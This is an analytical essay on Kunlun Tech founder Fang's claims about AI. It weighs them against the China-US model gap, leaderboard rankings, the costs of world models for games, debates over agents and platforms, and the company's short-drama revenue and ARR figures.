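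Neither half is about language models, and the reports of Fang's July interview and speech don't include an estimate of how far China trails in that field. They also don't include his reaction to DeepSeek, whose cheap reasoning model alarmed the American industry in January 2025. By May, Kunlun Tech had built Skywork-OR1 on models that DeepSeek had derived from that model. The boldest estimate at the time came from Kai-Fu Lee, who said the gap with the US had narrowed to three months in some areas, according to Free Malaysia Today's *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to 3 months, says 01.AI founder* (2025). Lee credited firms such as DeepSeek with using chips and algorithms more efficiently.

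Other Chinese developers were more cautious in January 2026. At a summit in Beijing, Justin Lin of Alibaba's Qwen team put the odds of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Tang Jie of Zhipu warned that the gap might be widening, but Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years. In April, DeepSeek's V4 still trailed its American competitors on benchmarks, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

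Moonshot's Kimi K3 then brought China much closer in July. It came first in one ranking of web-interface coding, and Bank of America analysts put its price at half that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to O'Brien's *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own* (2026). In August it was third on the Vals Index, a broader ranking, behind two Claude models, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). The American researcher Nathan Lambert, who had toured Chinese laboratories that spring, put the American lead at about five or six months and expected it to grow to between six months and a year over the following twelve months, according to 虎嗅's *美国AI研究员Nathan Lambert中国行* (2026).

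The gap between Chinese and US models varies a lot by area, which a single number doesn't show. 虎嗅's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), an assessment based mainly on what people were using, found Chinese models level or ahead in some areas, including small open models, Chinese conversation and short video. It put them one to two years behind in long programming tasks and two to four years from steady use by companies worldwide. Kunlun Tech works mostly in the areas where the gap is smallest, which may be one reason Fang talks about video and robots rather than chatbots.

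Chinese developers largely attribute the gap to computing resources. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors that the biggest difference lay in resources. At the January summit, executives described American computing infrastructure as ten to a hundred times larger than China's. This is a problem for Fang's argument, because ten million hours of video are of little use without the chips to train models on them. If the data becomes as cheap as he expects, computing power, where the United States is strongest, will make up a larger share of the total cost.

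Lambert also counted data as an American advantage, because China largely lacks an industry that pays skilled professionals to write training material for language models. Fang is talking about recordings of manual work, so both can be right. But Lambert's example suggests that having many skilled people isn't enough without someone to organise and pay them, since China has plenty of lawyers and programmers too.

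China's range of industries may not help as directly as Fang expects. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University named application and industrialisation among the challenges facing Chinese AI, in an interview for 观察者网's *与美国AI竞争，中国遇到哪些困难* (2026). The range of industries plausibly helps China collect data, but turning that into a lead in robots depends on chips and on factories agreeing to take part, and Fang offers no evidence on either.

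### Jobs, safety and regulation

Neither the July interview nor the account of Fang's speech covers AI safety, regulation or the loss of human control. Hassabis, by contrast, warned in his October interview that the public was unprepared for AGI and argued that bad regulation would do more harm than none. At an investor roadshow, Kunlun Tech attributed its head start partly to being among the first companies to go through regulatory approval, according to 格隆匯's *崑崙萬維(300418.SZ):“All in”AGI與AIGC的戰略方針十分明確、堅定*.

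Fang did touch on jobs in the speech, saying that AI music would lower the barrier to making songs and would not replace musicians. On a panel the same day, DoNews reported, he said that an average song used to cost 200,000 to a million yuan to produce and now costs less than one yuan with Kunlun Tech's software. Much of the old cost was presumably pay for musicians, arrangers and sound engineers. More people may well make songs at the new price, but it is hard to see how all of those professionals would keep their income.

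Kunlun Tech's August press release is blunter. It quotes a securities analyst who compares AI with the camera, which "first destroyed the economic foundation of realist painting" and later gave rise to cinema. On this view, new work eventually appears, but not necessarily for the people who lost their old work.

The same question applies to Fang's plan for robots. The people whose hands are filmed would be teaching machines to do their jobs, for perhaps 10 yuan an hour, and the money might go to their employers. According to 钛媒体, the equipment now in development includes wearable cameras that are easier to conceal. That makes consent a practical problem for anyone hoping to collect ten million hours of video, and the interview doesn't cover it.

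## Agents, video, music and short drama

Fang thinks AI creates value in the content industry by lowering the cost and skill needed to make things, which is why he forecasts a billion creators serving seven billion people. In his July interview with 钛媒体, he explained further that AI video might never produce a hit like *Kewang*, a 1990 Chinese television drama that emptied the streets, but it can serve an enormous number of niche tastes. He expects at least as many people to make video as now write web novels.

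The comparison with web novels is the more cautious forecast by far, since China has tens of millions of web novelists. A billion creators would have an average audience of seven people. For every creator to earn $1,000 a year, each of those seven would have to spend about $143, for a worldwide total of $1 trillion. Most of the billion would therefore be making things for fun, and the steadier income would go to whoever sells them the tools or runs the app. Fang said that video generation is the most heavily used kind of paid model access this year, and that one large Chinese company gets more than half its income (presumably its income from models) from it.

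Music is an early test of Fang's theory, because people can already make a song for almost nothing. The streaming service Deezer received 10,000 AI songs a day in early 2025 and 75,000 a day by the summer of 2026, or 44% of new uploads, according to 极客公园's *AI 音乐走到「该怎么做」* (2026). In October, Deezer's own *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) put the figure at nearly 90,000. Yet these tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, which must hold the share down. Still, the theory depends on people listening to the songs, and so far only the number of songs has multiplied. Most people who try making a song with AI also give up after one attempt, according to 机器之心.

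Fang told 钛媒体 that technology is no longer the obstacle to AI films and that a hit in cinemas is only a matter of time. Gong Yu, who runs the streaming company iQiyi, said in KrASIA's *AI can decentralize film and TV production for the better* that AI-generated short videos still lack the clarity a big screen needs, but he expected developers to fix this within six months to a year.

### The claims to be first in the world

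In an undated interview that 赵 quotes, Fang said Kunlun Tech was first in the world in music models and had "just" taken first place in a global video ranking. The Artificial Analysis arena supports the video claim. According to 李, the company's video model, SkyReels V4, came first there in March 2026 in two categories, generating video with sound from text and from an image. The arena ranks silent video separately, so these results cover only part of the field.

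An arena shows people two clips made from the same prompt, asks which they prefer, and turns the votes into ratings. With the usual Elo formula, which comes from chess, the chance that model A beats model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A model that leads by 20 points should win about 53% of the time, so first place can mean a difference that few viewers would notice. It also says nothing about price or about whether a character keeps the same face over sixty episodes, which matters more to a maker of short dramas.

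Rankings of video models also go out of date quickly. ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 on 31 July, and within days Kunlun Tech had added it to SkyProduction, its workbench for making short dramas, 钛媒体 reported. Adding it made sense for customers, but Kunlun Tech would have had less reason to hurry if its own model were clearly the best. It is unclear whether SkyReels V4 still holds either first place in December.

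The music claim is weaker. AI云科技汇 doesn't name a ranking behind the company's July claim that Mureka is in the world's top two. Mureka may have slipped to second since Fang's interview, or he may have overstated its rank. The account does say that the model's score for following instructions accurately rose from 6.92 to 7.62 with version 9.5. This shows progress over the previous version but not a lead over Suno, an American company worth $5.4 billion according to 机器之心.

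### Two forecasts for games

In July, Fang gave two different forecasts for world models in games. In his speech, he said they would become the industry's infrastructure within three to five years. Open-world games would no longer need hundreds of people to build them by hand, because the world would grow as the player moved through it. In the interview after the forum, he said real game world models were at least three to five years away. The speech implies general use by 2031 at the latest, while the interview implies that a working product will arrive no earlier than 2029 to 2031.

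The interview forecast is more believable because Fang gave a reason. A world model has to generate every frame while someone is playing, and he said it must do this faster than a conventional 3D engine, which is hard at a bearable cost. Matrix-Game 3.5 produces 20 frames a second at 720p on a single graphics card and retains about a minute of play. Many games run at 60 frames a second, and a 1080p picture has 2.25 times as many pixels as a 720p one. If the work grows in proportion to both, the model would have to run nearly seven times as fast to reach 60 frames a second at 1080p. It would also still lose the details of places the player left more than about a minute earlier.

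It would also occupy one card per player. If a suitable card rents for two dollars an hour, 20 hours of play a month would cost the publisher 40 dollars per player. A conventional game runs on a machine the player has already bought.

The two forecasts are compatible if the speech was about making games and the interview was about running them. A studio could use a world model to draft scenery or test an idea, pay for the computing once, and ship an ordinary game. That could well happen within five years, but the worlds promised in the speech would evolve in real time around the player, which is expensive to run. Zhou is cautious here too. BestHub reports him saying that a GPT-4-level model, apparently meaning one for game worlds, may not appear until 2028.

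### Is the general agent a false proposition?

Fang calls the "general agent" a 伪命题, a false proposition, and says the large companies were wrong to choose it. 赵 quotes this without giving the date, the name of the interview or Fang's reasoning, so its meaning is partly guesswork. Fang most likely means that an agent built to do every job will do none of them well enough for people to pay for it.

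Kunlun Tech's own product fits that reading fairly well, at least at launch. When the company released Skywork Super Agents in May 2025, it complained in its publicity that agents on the market were general but not expert in anything. Skywork had five specialist agents for tasks such as documents, slides and spreadsheets, plus one general agent. But the company also advertised a first place on GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, which fits less well with the idea that general assistants are a mistake.

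Zhou has since described the product much more broadly. He calls it a "general operating system" for creators, using the same Chinese word for "general", 通用, that Fang uses for the agents he dismisses. The product could still count as specialised if it served only creators. However, according to BestHub, Zhou also has one-person companies in mind, and thinks AI can replace a finance manager, sales staff and a growth team, and may later negotiate with customers. An agent that did all of that would be general in the ordinary sense. Either Fang means something narrower than he appears to, or he and Zhou disagree about the product.

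The large companies have also become more selective. On 2 July 2026 Alibaba merged three agent products into one office product under the head of DingTalk, its workplace app, 钛媒体's *赛马结束，大厂各寻Agent主心骨* reported. Someone close to the industry told the outlet that the main risk had changed from backing the wrong direction to building the same thing several times over. This suggests that Alibaba was cutting duplication and still believed in agents, though Fang could fairly take the merger as a retreat from agents for everything.

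Codex and Claude Code, the coding tools that Kunlun Tech requires its staff to use, complicate the argument further. They are specialised products, as Fang would recommend, but they run on general-purpose models that their makers also sell for other work. Much of the specialisation is in the tools and instructions around the model, and Fang expects models to absorb those.

### Who gets absorbed

Fang's example of absorption is the "skill", a set of written instructions that an agent loads to do a particular job. An accountant might write one that explains how to reconcile a company's books, including the exceptions that only an accountant would know. Fang told 钛媒体 that developers trained the latest text models on skills written by experts in many industries, and easily acquired those industries' most valuable procedures that way. Once a model has learned a procedure, a start-up that sells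 the skill can offer customers little that the model doesn't.

The mechanism is plausible, though Fang didn't name a model or say how much better it became. But a written procedure doesn't include a client's records, a professional licence or anyone's trust, so a business that depends on those is safer than one that depends on clever instructions. Investors seem to share some of his worry. 钛媒体's *Agent的坠落，只用了一个夏天* describes funds that stopped looking at agents in the second half of 2026, a year after some agent start-ups had raised money without a product or revenue.

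This argument is hard to reconcile with the one about general agents. If models keep absorbing expert procedures, a general agent should get better at specialised work with each new model, and the specialist agents Fang seems to prefer should be the first to lose customers. He could answer that companies should own both the model and the product. That gives Kunlun Tech a reason to build models, but it doesn't show that Alibaba was wrong to build a general agent, since Alibaba has models too.

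By Fang's standard, some of Kunlun Tech's products are far more exposed to competition than others. Mureka runs on the company's own model, so a rival would have to make better music to displace it. Skywork's documents and slides are much more exposed, because every large model developer wants that work. ApiFree, which resells other developers' models, has almost no protection if those developers cut their prices or sell directly.

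Short drama, the biggest AI earner, is mostly safe for a different reason. Better video models don't come with viewers, so they can't easily replace an app that has a catalogue and a paying audience. They also help the app by making episodes cheaper to produce. But a drama company with no model of its own has the same advantages, as long as it can rent Seedance. Kunlun Tech's most successful AI business therefore gives little support to Fang's view that building only applications is dangerous.

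Fang advised start-ups to start from a real need and work back to the model that meets it. He said founders who think their model is powerful go looking for an industry to apply it to instead. Kunlun Tech hasn't always followed this advice, since Fang's own first test for choosing a field was whether the company's models were ahead in it.

### Do platforms lose their value?

赵 also quotes Fang's claim that AI is weakening the platform value of the large companies, again without giving his reasons. A platform is valuable because users and suppliers have to go through it. If an agent can find a flight or a pair of shoes wherever they are on sale, its user has less reason to open any particular app. And if anyone can make a drama, studios lose some of their control over supply.

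Control may instead move somewhere else. A column in 哈佛商业评论中文版 (2025) argues that platform companies are shifting from gathering traffic to controlling interfaces and deciding which capabilities a system calls on. If so, a company with a popular agent could be more powerful than one with a popular app, because the agent chooses for the user. The large companies are well placed to own such agents.

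The browser market gives Fang little help. Chrome's share rose from 66.59% to 72.24% in the year to June 2026, according to 钛媒体, while Google was adding AI to search. AI therefore seems not to have harmed the largest platform, at least over that period. Kunlun Tech's Opera fell from 324 million monthly users in 2022 to 289 million in mid-2025, and its gross margin on advertising fell from 65.5% to 44.6% between 2022 and the first half of 2025. OpenAI has already retired its own browser, Atlas.

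Kunlun Tech's advertising bill is stronger evidence against him. The company finds viewers for its dramas by buying ads from companies such as Meta and Google. If AI were making those platforms less valuable, Kunlun Tech ought to need them less, but its selling expenses have doubled. Zhou has called 2028 the year of the "platform economy" and hopes that Kunlun Tech will become an AI-native platform. He and Fang can both be right only if AI weakens old platforms without weakening new ones, and neither has explained why it would.

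### What the 800 million dollars measures

In July 2026 Kunlun Tech announced that its AI business had passed 800 million dollars in annual recurring revenue, up from about 400 million at the end of 2025. About 700 million of it came from short drama, mainly the paid app DramaWave. China Innovation Watch's *How China’s Kunlun is turning AI into cash* (2025) put DramaWave at 120 million dollars and more than 30 million downloads in May 2025. 虎嗅 gives monthly short drama figures for the later growth.

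| Month | Monthly receipts (million US dollars) | ARR (million US dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | about 10 | 120 |
| June 2025 | over 20 | 240 |
| December 2025 | nearly 36 | about 400 |
| March 2026 | over 48 | 570 |
| July 2026 | about 58 | 700 |

The doubling partly reflects a change in what the company counts. Until July it counted only short drama, and then it added about 100 million dollars from AI tools. Short drama alone grew by 60–75% in the half-year, depending on how one rounds the December figure. That is still very fast, but growth is slowing. Receipts rose by a third in the three months to March and by about a fifth in the next four months.

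The word "recurring" also overstates how dependable this income is. A software company's ARR usually comes from subscriptions or contracts, but DramaWave's viewers mostly pay drama by drama and can stop at any time, so its ARR is one month's receipts multiplied by twelve. 虎嗅 found no precedent for the measure among short-drama companies, but defended its use because receipts have climbed steadily. It also noted that customers' advance payments rose by 166 million yuan in the first quarter of 2026.

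Short drama's actual revenue in 2025 was 1.617 billion yuan, or 19.73% of the company's total, according to 钛媒体. Another reported figure, nearly 1.5 billion, would be only about 18%, so 1.617 billion fits the accounts better. It equals about 225 million dollars, a little over half of the year-end ARR, which is to be expected because receipts more than tripled between March and December. The 2026 results largely supported the projection. The AI segment brought in 4.32 billion yuan in the first nine months, or roughly 850 million dollars a year, although the segment also includes advertising and games.

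So the money is real, but ARR leaves out what it costs to get. Suppose a new viewer spends 10 dollars in the first month, and each month's spending is 70% of the month before. At the 79% gross margin that 钛媒体 gives for AI short drama, that viewer is worth

0.79 × 10 / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 26 dollars

to the company over time. If spending halves each month instead, the viewer is worth about 16 dollars. An advertising campaign that costs 20 dollars per viewer makes money in the first case and loses it in the second, but the first month adds the same 120 dollars of ARR in both.

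Judging by its accounts, Kunlun Tech seems close to this line or over it. In the first nine months of 2026 revenue rose by 54% and selling costs by 101%, 齐 reported. Selling costs therefore grew by about 2.93 billion yuan and revenue by 3.13 billion, or 0.93 yuan of selling costs for each additional yuan of revenue, which is more than even a 79% gross margin would cover. The selling costs are for the whole company, and some of the advertising will have won viewers who keep paying next year. But nobody can tell whether the growth pays for itself unless the company publishes how long viewers stay and how much they spend.

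It is also unclear how much of the income is due to AI. According to 虎嗅, AI generates more than 80% of the new content on the company's drama platforms, which should make episodes much cheaper to produce. But that figure covers only new content, and viewers may spend most of their money on older dramas or ones made without AI. ReelShort and DramaBox, two of the largest rivals, built their audiences with dramas that used human actors, so people were paying for this kind of story before AI could make it.
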